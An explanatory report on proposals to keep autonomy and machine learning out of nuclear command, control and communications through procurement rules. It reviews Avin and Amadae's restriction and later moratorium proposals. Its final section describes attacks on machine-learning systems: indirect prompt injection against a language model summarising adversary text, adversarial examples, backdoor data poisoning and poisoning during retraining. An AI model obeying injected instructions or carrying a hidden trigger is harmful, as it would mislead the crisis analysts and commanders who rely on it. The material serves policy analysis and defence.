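# Procurement restrictions on autonomy and machine learning in nuclear command systems

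## What are nuclear command systems, and how does the military buy them?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of nuclear attack, support its leaders while they decide what to do, and carry their orders to the forces that hold the weapons. Every nuclear-armed state has some form of NC3. The American and Russian networks are vast and date largely from the Cold War, while China's is simpler and newer, and India and Pakistan have compact systems (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, 2025). Most public evidence concerns the United States, whose network has about 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

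In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) proposed that nuclear-armed states keep autonomy and machine learning out of nuclear command systems. Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Machine learning produces software whose behaviour developers derive from data instead of writing it out as rules. The exclusion would be part of procurement policy, which covers the laws, budget conditions, contract terms, tests and certifications that govern what a military may buy and field. The essay is a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) volume *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019). It looks beyond nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to what Avin and Amadae call NC4ISR, which adds computers and the intelligence,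 surveillance and reconnaissance that feed NC3.

### From a warning to an order

When a missile leaves its silo, its engines burn hot for a few minutes, and the infrared sensors of an American satellite constellation, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), detect the heat. Software compares the signal with preset thresholds and automatically raises an alert if the signal exceeds them. According to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight. The radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

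*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, divides the handling of this information into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Surveillance is the detection and tracking itself. During correlation, analysts and software combine the sensor reports with intelligence on potentially hostile events. During warning, operators watch automated displays and talk to the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. Assessment is a human judgement. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, judges whether an attack on North America is under way. The commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, validates missile warnings for other regions.

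Commanders want two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, to report the same event. It is a little unclear how strict this practice is. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The US Department of Defense says, less strictly, that a second source helps to clarify the situation and makes the assessment as credible as possible, which seems to allow an assessment based on a single source.

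The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then receive the assessment in an emergency communications conference. Advisers brief the president on the military options and their likely diplomatic and legal consequences, all within the minutes of a missile's flight. Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

If the president gives an order, staff in a command post turn it into an emergency action message, a coded instruction that includes proof of its origin. The command post may be the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon or an E-4B, a converted airliner that stands ready to take off within minutes. The message travels by several routes in case some have failed: telephone lines and undersea cables, satellites, relay aircraft, and very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater far enough to reach a submerged submarine.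 Crews check that the message is authentic before they act on it. NC3 must also be able to carry an order to stop.

Nearly all of this sequence belongs to NC3. The Department's list of NC3 functions runs from monitoring the situation and planning through decision-making to directing and managing forces, so the warning sensors are part of NC3. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) also includes the systems that distribute emergency action messages.

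The parts that belong only to NC4ISR are mostly upstream. They include the reconnaissance satellites that photographed the silo in the months before the launch, the intelligence that analysts add at the correlation step, and the databases used to prepare the president's options. In one such database, the Defense Intelligence Agency records how well each potential target would withstand a nuclear weapon. Avin and Amadae also include the simulators on which planners test strategies and even the networks that bring news to civilian officials.

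The boundary is not sharp. Avin and Amadae classify communications-relay satellites as "peripheral" systems, whereas the Congressional Research Service lists a constellation of such satellites as part of NC3.

### The always/never requirement

American NC3 must meet two competing demands. When the president orders a launch, operators must always be able to carry it out, whatever the condition of the network. No weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. Cortino and Murphy call these the "always/never" requirement and regard it as essential to credible deterrence.

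Measures that help prevent unauthorized launches tend to make authorized launches less reliable, and vice versa. For example, requiring crews to enter an additional code makes it harder for a rogue officer to launch, but also for a loyal crew whose radio link has just failed.

Avin and Amadae restate the requirement in computer security terms, as a policy that the whole system must enforce. Authorised personnel must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and launch that response, and unauthorised personnel must never be able to launch. Adding detection to the requirement matters because a president who properly orders a launch based on a false warning would not break either half of the simpler rule.

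### Fixed rules, autonomy and machine learning

Much of the sequence from warning to order already runs on software. The oldest kind follows fixed rules written by a programmer, such as "if the heat signal passes this level, raise an alert" in missile warning. In the thesis *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, US Navy officer Falcone (2019) describes these as condition-action rules. Anyone who knows the rules can predict the program's output, but the program cannot handle conditions that its designers did not foresee.

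A system is more autonomous the less a person does while it runs. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) treats autonomy as a complex form of automation in which a machine executes a task without human intervention. It notes that experts disagree about where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins. An autonomous system may use fixed rules or machine learning. The standard nuclear example is the Soviet Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which the United Nations University's *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability* describes as a fully automated command system for use only after an attack had destroyed the Soviet nuclear command.

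The term "machine learning" describes how software was developed. In the most common method, developers collect many examples, such as sensor tracks that experts have labelled "missile" or "not a missile". The program predicts a label for each example, compares its prediction with the expert's label, and adjusts its internal numbers to make later predictions more accurate. The result is a model, which is a large set of numbers with no list of rules to read. SIPRI compares it to a black box because engineers can observe the inputs and outputs but find the computation in between hard to understand. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a nuclear example from 2024, when the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, and is intended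 to reduce false tracks.

A large language model is a machine-learning model that is trained on very large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a request. Saltini and colleagues report that OpenAI has arranged for researchers with security clearances at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, to test its models on research tasks that include nuclear scenarios. That work is outside the chain of warnings and orders. Scanning diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension would be closer to it. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that militaries often use language-processing software for this, but the paper names no particular system, and such software includes more than large language models.

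Of these technologies, fixed-rule automation is the one that has been part of early warning for decades. In the late 1950s the United States connected its air defence centres through the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, which linked early warning to the control of interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. The radars of the time, a line of 57 stations around the Arctic Circle, could detect bombers but not the intercontinental missile the Soviet Union developed in 1957. The Air Force therefore completed a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and added infrared satellites, the predecessors of SBIRS, in the 1970s. Agahi describes the present arrangement as semi-automated, with machines doing the detection and tracking and human operators interpreting the results.

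Mishra and Reiner use "artificial intelligence" for both rule-based missile warning and trained models, so their statement that it has been integral to nuclear systems for decades is little evidence of how long those systems have used machine learning. Their more recent example is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.

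### Five example components

Five pieces of equipment, some close to the launch order and some far from it, show how varied the purchases are.

| Component | Step it serves | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-detection software | Surveillance | Compares sensor data with thresholds and raises alerts; machine-learning versions are in development |
| Shared communications satellite | Conference, transmission of orders | Carries protected traffic for nuclear and conventional forces |
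| Decision-support display | Assessment, conference, decision | Shows commanders the situation, the options and their likely consequences |
| Launch-order authentication | Transmission of orders | Lets crews verify that an order is genuine |
| Maintenance-prediction tool | None directly | Estimates from past failures which equipment will fail next |

The satellite in the table corresponds to a real constellation, Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF), which the Space Force operates. Nuclear and conventional missions both depend on it, an arrangement specialists call entanglement.

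Saltini and colleagues report that decision-support software of the kind in the table already runs in the command centres of STRATCOM and NORAD. They also describe pre-programmed systems that rapidly compose the order as an authenticated message once the president has made the decision.

The maintenance tool does not process warnings or orders, although warning depends on radars being in service. Mishra and Reiner list failure prediction among the historical uses of machine learning in NC3, but they give little evidence for this. The research they cite comes from a US Army laboratory that trained algorithms for constrained environments and coalition operations, with no stated link to nuclear equipment.

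### How the Department of Defense buys a component

Missile-detection software can illustrate the stages between an idea and a working system. These stages overlap, and programmes often return to an earlier one. At each stage, someone has the authority to write or apply a rule that excludes a technology.

A purchase starts from a requirement, a statement of what the equipment must do. Presidential directives are the authoritative source of requirements for NC3, and officials translate them into measurable, testable criteria. For detection software, the criteria might cover how fast it must report a launch and how many false alarms are tolerable. An exclusion of machine learning could be another criterion, such as a requirement that every alert follow from written rules that a reviewer can read. Officials can also overlook nuclear needs at this stage. Hays and Miniero (2024) warn in *Modernizing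 Space-Based NC3* that the Department may be giving too little priority to NC3 requirements as it moves to more dispersed satellite networks.

The administration asks Congress for money each year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Congress can attach conditions to the money it grants. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, for example, it limited the Air Force's access to certain funds until the service submitted a report on how it would acquire an airborne command post. Congress could use a similar condition to forbid spending on machine learning in a named programme.

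Once the programme office expects funding, it consults companies and publishes a solicitation, which invites them to bid. In December 2025, for instance, the Air Force announced an industry day, a briefing for possible suppliers, on a programme to take over missions from the Navy's E-6B command and relay aircraft. A solicitation sets out what companies may offer, and could exclude bids that contain trained models or require bidders to declare them.

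The contract turns the winning bid into binding obligations. In April 2024, for example, the Department awarded Sierra Nevada Corporation a contract to build the replacement for the E-4B. A contract for detection software could prohibit trained models anywhere in the delivered code and require the supplier to obtain the same promise from its subcontractors.

Next, the contractor and then the government test the system against the criteria from the requirement stage. The US Department of Defense evaluates elements of NC3 through exercises, tests and analysis. A test might require evaluators to trace each alert back to a written rule, which is possible with fixed-rule software but not with most current machine-learning models.

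Besides performing well in tests, equipment must receive nuclear certification, a formal finding that it meets nuclear safety and security standards, before anyone uses it with nuclear weapons. Warning systems also go through rigorous testing and certification. If the standards ruled out machine learning, the certifying authority could refuse a component that contained it, even if the contract had allowed that component.

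Fielding means installing the equipment, training its operators and putting it into use. The parts of one system may arrive years apart. In February 2024 the commander of STRATCOM told Congress that the AEHF satellites were fully deployed, while the command-post terminals that use them were still nearing full deployment. A commander who receives a component with an optional machine-learning feature could be under orders to keep it off.

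Software keeps changing after the military buys it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the services periodically upgrade the warning radars and the system that assesses attacks. An upgrade could replace a fixed rule with a trained model without changing the equipment's name or place in the network. An exclusion that applied to new purchases would miss this change unless it also covered updates, for instance by requiring a new certification whenever a supplier adds a trained model.

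## What exactly would the proposed restriction forbid?

Avin and Amadae set out the restriction in three sentences of their chapter. They say states should limit how much information and communications technology they integrate into NC4ISR, avoid introducing autonomy and machine learning in particular, and reflect this in their procurement policies. Most of the detail is in a table of protective measures, which is stricter than those three sentences in some places and looser in others.

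### The argument for abstaining

The argument starts from the trusted computing base, a computer security term for the parts of a system whose failure would break its security policy. For nuclear deterrence, that policy is the always/never requirement. The program that checks whether a launch order is genuine belongs to this base because an error could let a forged order through, but a program that prints the crews' duty rosters probably does not. Avin and Amadae include every NC4ISR system whose failure could break the requirement.

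Deterrence also depends on what governments believe about these systems. A state wants its rivals to know that it can retaliate, but an intruder in its networks tries to stay hidden, so the state may not realise that part of a system no longer works. A government that wrongly trusts its systems may make reckless threats, and one that overestimates the damage may feel pressure to strike first.

Large programs contain mistakes that a patient attacker can find and exploit. Engineers respond by testing, proving mathematically that parts of the code are free of certain errors, and shrinking the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can interact with the system. They can shrink it by removing functions, closing inputs or disconnecting the system from every network. Avin and Amadae argue that autonomy makes the attack surface harder to shrink, because a system that handles complex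 situations by itself needs many functions and inputs. Trained models are also harder to inspect than written rules. An attacker can craft an input, called an adversarial example, that reliably makes a trained model give a wrong output, and in 2019 nobody had found a robust defence.

This part of the case is weaker for autonomy than for machine learning. Avin and Amadae acknowledge that a developer can write out and scrutinise the rules of an autonomous system. They object to the extra inputs and functions, but this objection barely applies to a simple device with one sensor and one action.

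Avin and Amadae doubt that a government can rely on deterring cyberattacks instead of removing the weaknesses. The US government presented the threat of nuclear retaliation as such a deterrent in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. Deterrence has a poor record against spying and other covert action, which cyber operations resemble, and the victim may not detect the attack or may blame the wrong state. Each new trigger for nuclear use also adds a way for a false alarm to end in war.

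A state can control what it puts into its own nuclear command systems, but it cannot stop a rival from using machine learning to search the state's software for flaws or to influence its officials. The restriction gives no protection against either. Avin and Amadae conclude that autonomy and machine learning cannot currently be added to nuclear command systems without creating new vulnerabilities, so states should leave them out. They give strict procurement guidelines as one example of how to do this.

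The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. New vulnerabilities are a reason to exclude a technology only if they outweigh its benefits, and a warning system with fewer false alarms would also serve the always/never requirement. Avin and Amadae do not make this comparison for NC3. They think autonomy and machine learning are more likely to appear in peripheral systems, but concede that it is hard to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. They reply that well-funded adversaries have the time to look for such a path, which is a fair reason for caution but does not show how large the risk is.

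### The measures, target by target

Avin and Amadae group their measures for each target into protection in peacetime, detection of probing, and response to an attack. The exclusions are all peacetime protections. The table below summarises them. ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

| Target | Autonomy and machine learning (ML) | Other peacetime protections | ML for monitoring |
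|---|---|---|---|
| Decision procedures | Excluded | Strict protocols, secure communication, more decision time | No permission given |
| NC3 | Excluded | Redundancy, isolation, secure sourcing, formal verification, no external contracts | No permission given |
| Nuclear ISR | Excluded | Redundant and varied sensors, no external contracts | No permission given |
| Conventional ISR | Cost–benefit analysis and risk assessment; treated as nuclear if entangled | None listed | Allowed |
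| Nuclear and military personnel | No rule | Vetting, training, competitive careers | Allowed |
| Public opinion | No rule | Education, trust, work with the media | Allowed |
| Infrastructure | No rule | Better cyber-defences, with priority for high-value assets | Allowed |
| Supply chain (manuscript only) | No rule | Trusted sources, security requirements, bespoke systems for NC3 | Allowed |
| Research, testing, simulation and maintenance | No rule | Procurement guidelines, security budget, vetted staff | No permission given |

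In a note, Avin and Amadae extend "decision procedures" to include crisis intelligence and assessment, and nuclear planning systems. The restriction would therefore forbid a trained model that only ranked options for the president, even though a person would still choose among them.

The NC3 entry is the longest, and two of its positive requirements would by themselves keep out most machine learning. Formal verification means proving that code meets its specification, which engineers can do for small rule-based programs but not, in general, for large trained models. System isolation cuts off the outside data that many models depend on. The entry also calls for cryptographic guarantees. A device that checks a code on an incoming message does so without a person directing each step, so "no autonomy" cannot sensibly mean no automation.

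The meaning of "no external contracts" is much less clear. The phrase appears only in the table, for NC3 and nuclear ISR, and Avin and Amadae never explain it. Taken literally, it would bar the companies that build American nuclear command equipment, such as Sierra Nevada Corporation, and leave procurement policy with little to regulate, since the government would have to make the equipment itself. The phrase could also be read more narrowly, to mean that outside firms should not have continuing access to the systems. That would fit the chapter's description of civilian contractors as part of the attack surface, and the entry's recommendation of secure sourcing, which implies that there are suppliers.

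For nuclear ISR, Avin and Amadae want several sensors that rely on different physical phenomena, and "intelligence fusion", which combines reports from many sources. Under the proposed restriction, analysts would have to combine the reports themselves or with fixed-rule software. NORAD's Pathfinder tool could remain only if it contained no trained models.

Conventional ISR faces a lighter rule, with an exception that could cover much of it. A reconnaissance satellite that serves only conventional forces would need a cost–benefit analysis and a risk assessment. If nuclear planners also used its images, the satellite would be entangled and would fall under the full nuclear exclusion in the table. Avin and Amadae are more lenient in the accompanying text, where they cite entanglement as a reason either to restrict autonomy and machine learning severely in conventional ISR or, at a minimum, to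 carry out the two assessments. Because the United States uses so many sensors and satellites for both missions, the restriction's reach would depend greatly on which version was adopted.

Avin and Amadae allow machine learning as a monitoring tool in areas further from the weapons. A security office could use it to flag unusual activity on an employee's account or to watch for foreign influence campaigns. They don't extend this permission to NC3 or nuclear ISR. They give no reason for the difference, but a monitoring tool that fails further from the weapons would usually leave the warning and the launch order intact. Together with the exclusion, the lack of permission seems to rule out machine-learning software that looks for intruders on NC3 networks, a defensive use that many security engineers would want.

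The supply-chain entry, the one most directly about procurement, is in the authors' manuscript but not in the table that SIPRI published. The published version lists some of its contents, such as testing and recalls, under infrastructure but omits trusted sources and bespoke systems for NC3. It is unclear whether this was deliberate.

### The five example components under the restriction

The proposed restriction would forbid missile-detection software that uses a trained model, whether officials class it as NC3 or as nuclear ISR. It would allow the older version, which uses fixed thresholds, unless "autonomy" includes raising an alert automatically. A decision-support display could show data and fixed calculations but could not use a trained model to recommend a response. The restriction would not affect launch-order authentication as long as it relied on ordinary cryptography.

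The shared communications satellite is harder to classify. If it counts as part of NC3, the exclusion applies in full. If it is one of the peripheral systems that Avin and Amadae discuss, no entry in their table covers it, because they apply the entanglement rule only to conventional ISR and a communications satellite does not gather intelligence.

The maintenance-prediction tool would be allowed, subject to procurement guidelines and a security budget. The same conditions would apply to simulators, although Avin and Amadae elsewhere name them as a possible route for an attacker. A simulator that counted as a nuclear planning system would instead fall under the exclusion for decision procedures.

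Avin and Amadae say that the emphasis on the restriction should grow as a component gets closer to critical decision-making or to command and control, but they apply the same "no autonomy; no ML" to decision procedures, NC3 and nuclear ISR.

### What Avin and Amadae leave open

A procurement official could not copy this restriction into a regulation, because Avin and Amadae offer no legal text and do not define the software they want to exclude. An earlier chapter of the SIPRI volume distinguishes automatic, automated and autonomous systems, but Avin and Amadae do not adopt any of its definitions. In one borderline case, an engineer might use machine learning to find the best alert threshold and then write that number into an ordinary fixed-rule program. The finished program would contain no trained model, although one had shaped its behaviour.

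The proposal also does not name an authority to inspect the software, grant exceptions or penalise a supplier who concealed a trained model. It does not estimate how much the restriction would cost or how much it would reduce performance.

The proposal refers to "introducing" and "integrating" the technologies, which suggests a rule for new equipment and upgrades. It does not specify whether a state should remove autonomy or machine learning already in service, or when the restriction should end. The argument depends on what engineers can "currently" achieve, so better defences against adversarial examples would weaken it, but the proposal includes no test for when those defences are good enough.

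Some of these omissions are natural in a 14-page essay that covers much more than procurement. In addition to the unilateral measures, Avin and Amadae propose international norms against targeting NC4ISR and nuclear personnel and against using autonomy and machine learning as weapons in cyberattacks. They also want nuclear-armed states to share good security practices, including abstaining.

### The debt to the Nuclear Threat Initiative

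Avin and Amadae present the exclusion as an existing recommendation that they endorse, and attribute it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that former US senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded in 2001. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) set out NTI's recommendations in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* after consulting a study group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts.

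The page that Avin and Amadae cite lists nine recommendations, and none concerns autonomy or machine learning. The closest passages come later in the report, where Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest reducing complexity and keeping or increasing the reliance on nondigital systems. They also write that decisions to automate and network critical nuclear systems will require "balancing" the benefits against the added cyber risk. NTI was thus asking for benefits to be weighed against risks in nuclear systems. Avin and Amadae accept that approach only for conventional ISR, and the categorical exclusion of autonomy and machine learning from nuclear systems is their own proposal.

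The rest of their argument draws more clearly on NTI's work. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer had already argued that technical security measures alone could not give enough confidence in nuclear systems. They relied partly on a 2013 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found that the United States could not be confident its critical information technology would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. Their recommendations included more time for decisions, more resilient NC3, a permanent group of experts, and norms against cyberattacks on nuclear systems, all of which reappear in the 2019 chapter.

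The NTI study group also debated whether a president who received a warning of attack should be able to order a delayed nuclear response. The order would take effect only after a set period, such as ten hours, and the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. Supporters thought this would relieve the pressure to decide within minutes. Some members objected that it could take people out of the loop, and others feared that it would make a president more willing to give the order. The idea also shows how two of the measures could conflict. If software held the order and released it when the time ran out, the delay would increase decision time, as Avin and Amadae want, but the arrangement would be a form of autonomy, which they exclude from the same procedure.

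### Later calls for a moratorium or a ban

Alice Saltini made the closest later proposal in a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. She called for a moratorium on neural networks, the layered models behind most recent machine learning, in critical NC3 systems. Her proposal is narrower than the 2019 restriction because it would still allow rule-based software and would not cover the wider NC4ISR.

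Saltini wants all nine nuclear-armed states to agree to the moratorium, starting with talks among the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. She cites the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear testing as a precedent, because it gave the government time to develop alternatives to testing and later helped it support a test-ban treaty. Her proposal does not rely on procurement, but a state that joined would still need some way to instruct its own buyers, and a procurement rule would be an obvious choice.

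Saltini's moratorium is temporary, though the condition for lifting it varies. At one point she wants it to last until neural networks are "fully explainable", which might never happen. At another, she wants it to last until states have robust criteria for deploying them or the models have become substantially more interpretable and reliable. In a longer report, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2024) asked the nuclear-weapon states to agree on a moratorium for "high-risk" AI models, so the scope would depend on an assessment of each model's risk.

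Later that year, in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Yanliang Pan (2024) argued that categorical promises to keep a human in the loop or to exclude certain types of advanced AI create a false sense of security, because nobody has shown that they bring the risk below any particular level. They want states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, and to choose whatever technology meets it. Their proposal does not involve procurement either, although a government could make such a limit a contract requirement.

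The objection does apply to Avin and Amadae. Excluding machine learning does not make the remaining equipment safe. In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of a missile attack on the United States, as Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recount. Saltini and Pan would estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail and calculate the chance that they all fail together. But this method suits accidents better than attacks, because an intelligent attacker looks for ways to make the safeguards fail together, and past failure rates are a poor guide to whether the attacker will succeed. Saltini and Pan accept that confident estimates may prove infeasible.

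The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has advocated both prohibiting and managing uses of AI. On a web page for a film about AI and nuclear war, it urges countries to "draw lines on prohibiting uses of AI in NC3", which implies that some uses would remain legal. Its *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, combines principles for responsible use in NC3 with a prohibition on offensive AI capacities. The framework relies on voluntary national measures, international collaboration and a high-level political declaration. A procurement rule could be one of the voluntary measures, but the framework is not based on one.

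The Nuclear Threat Initiative has also stopped short of a general exclusion. Its later paper, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, supports a ban on fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems until engineers understand the technology better, and advises against automated retaliatory launch. In July 2026, participants in a Vatican conference of Nobel laureates and others called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The word "reckless" leaves room for integration that a government considers careful.

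There appear to be few direct replies to Avin and Amadae, and the procurement idea received little attention even in the SIPRI volume that contained it. The volume's executive summary lists no-first-use policies, lower alert levels, exchanges of information, and agreements on human control over launch decisions, but not a procurement exclusion. Human involvement has since become a key focus of the wider discussion, as described in SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), but a government can promise to keep people involved without excluding any software.

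## How does machine learning make a command system easier to attack or deceive?

The security case for the restriction depends on trained models having weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Researchers have documented several, mostly in civilian systems that classify images or process text. It is less certain how far these weaknesses would apply to nuclear command, where an attacker would usually know far less about the target than a researcher knows about a public model.

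### A larger attack surface

Suppose a military replaces threshold-based missile-detection software with a trained model. An attacker could already tamper with the sensor, the program or the threshold. With the model, the attacker could also tamper with the training recordings, the labels that experts gave them, the training code, and the file of numbers that training produces. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes all of these in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It also notes that many AI systems remain open to conventional cyberattacks on the computers that run them.

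Developers may also give a trained model more kinds of input. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) recounts that the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended using AI to combine several sensors in early warning, partly to eliminate false detections. Combining infrared and radar ought to make deception harder, because an attacker would have to fool both. NIST reports that this often fails in practice. In experiments on models that take in several kinds of data, attackers could change the output by altering only one kind, even when the others were still correct. A single model that combined infrared and radar could therefore undermine the practice of seeking two independent sources. Keeping two separate detectors, and having a person or a written rule compare them, would preserve that practice.

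An adversary can influence a command system's inputs even if the system is disconnected from outside networks. Warning and intelligence systems monitor the adversary, who controls part of what they observe, such as the path of a missile, the objects released alongside it, or the articles in a state newspaper. Decoys can also fool systems that use fixed rules, but a trained model gives the adversary more ways to try to deceive it.

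A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document, a technique called indirect prompt injection. According to NIST, researchers have used it to make systems produce wrong summaries and suppress particular sources. A model that summarised the foreign press for crisis analysts would process text that an adversary could write. NIST says that current defences do not offer full protection, and suggests that designers assume such attacks are possible whenever a model handles untrusted text.

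### Small changes that alter the output

An adversarial example can be described with very little mathematics. Let *x* be the list of numbers that a sensor produces, and let *f(x)* be the label that the model assigns to it. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

*f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*.

The first part means that the label changes, and the second means that no number in the list changes by more than a small amount, *ε*.

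A simple model shows why small changes to the input can deceive a detector. Suppose the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and reports a missile if the total exceeds a threshold. If every input moves by *ε* in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by *ε* times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.02 per pixel, the total falls by 2. A missile that had scored 1.5 above the threshold would then go unreported. By contrast, a detector that compares one heat reading with a threshold is vulnerable to a change of 0.02 only if the reading is already within 0.02 of the threshold.

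Neural networks are much more complicated than this sum, and researchers still debate why adversarial examples are so common in them. One explanation NIST mentions is that image models rely on features that do not match human perception. Tamburrini gives two well-known results in which small changes that a person would hardly notice made image models classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles.

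Attackers can also make such changes to physical objects. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. In one study that NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change.

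The nuclear case differs because a state should be able to deny a rival the access that two kinds of attack need. The strongest attacks assume full knowledge of the model. Others need only the ability to submit inputs and see the answers, typically fewer than 1,000 times. Without either, an attacker could still build a substitute model, find an adversarial example for it, and hope that the same input fools the real one. This often works in experiments, but a government planning to hide a missile attack could not test it on the real model beforehand and would be risking its survival on an untested method. An attacker who only wanted to cause confusion or a false alarm could accept a lower chance of success.

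### Is there a robust defence now?

Researchers had worked on adversarial examples for several years by 2019, when Avin and Amadae wrote that nobody had found a robust solution. Many proposed defences have failed. NIST describes one team that bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences by tailoring an attack to each.

Three approaches have held up better. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the data with the correct labels. In randomised smoothing, they run the model on many noisy copies of an input and take the most common answer. For some inputs, this gives a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size won't alter the answer. In formal verification, they try to prove that no change within specified limits would alter the output. All three reduce accuracy or require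 much more computation, and NIST concluded in March 2025 that designing models that resist these attacks while staying accurate "remains an open problem".

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy by comparing all 186 models on a public leaderboard of adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models on unaltered pictures. The leaderboard also records accuracy under a standard set of four attacks. The table shows three of the paper's four tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet is a larger collection in 1,000 categories. A permitted change of 8/255 means each colour value may move by up to about 3 per cent of its full range.

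| Test | Permitted change | Defended models | Mean accuracy, unaltered pictures | Mean accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The averages include older and weaker models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.3 per cent under attack. It made about 13 times as many errors on unaltered pictures as the best undefended model, and under attack it still misclassified about a quarter of the pictures, including those it would have got wrong anyway.

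Some of the gap in accuracy is due to the best ordinary models often using better designs, rather than to the defence. When Bunzel compared each defended CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points. In two cases across the four tests, the defended model slightly outperformed its ordinary counterpart. The leaderboard models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer methods may do better. However, stronger attacks than these four are possible, and accuracy against them could be lower.

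The 2019 statement still appears to hold for a defence that is strong and loses little accuracy, although partial defences now exist. This would be an awkward choice for missile warning, because a defended model might raise more false alarms when nobody is attacking it in return for fewer errors if someone does. However, none of these experiments used missile-warning data, and a task with two categories and a few well-understood signals might be easier to defend than one with 1,000 categories of photographs.

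### Poisoned data and compromised suppliers

An attacker can also use data poisoning, adding or altering training examples so that the finished model makes particular mistakes. In a common form, the altered examples all contain a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and have the wrong label. The finished model works normally until the trigger appears. Developers would not find this backdoor by checking ordinary accuracy, which it barely affects.

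*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised language models to a similar degree at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data. These results contradicted many researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for very large models. The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers adapt a finished model to a task.

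For nuclear systems, this result matters mainly where developers start from a general language model that someone else trained on internet text, since an outsider could plausibly insert 250 documents into that text. A missile-detection model would learn from military recordings, which outsiders should not be able to alter or add to. The experiment doesn't show how many false recordings an attacker would need to corrupt such a model, but it suggests that a large volume of clean data is poor protection against an insider who can add a few bad examples.

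Attackers can also exploit retraining. Engineers retrain some detectors of attacks on industrial equipment on data collected while the plant is running, to keep up with gradual changes. NIST describes research in which an attacker imitated faulty sensors during this retraining, which caused the detector to miss real attacks later. A warning model regularly retrained on live sensor data would have a similar weakness, because a rival could shape that data through its own missile tests.

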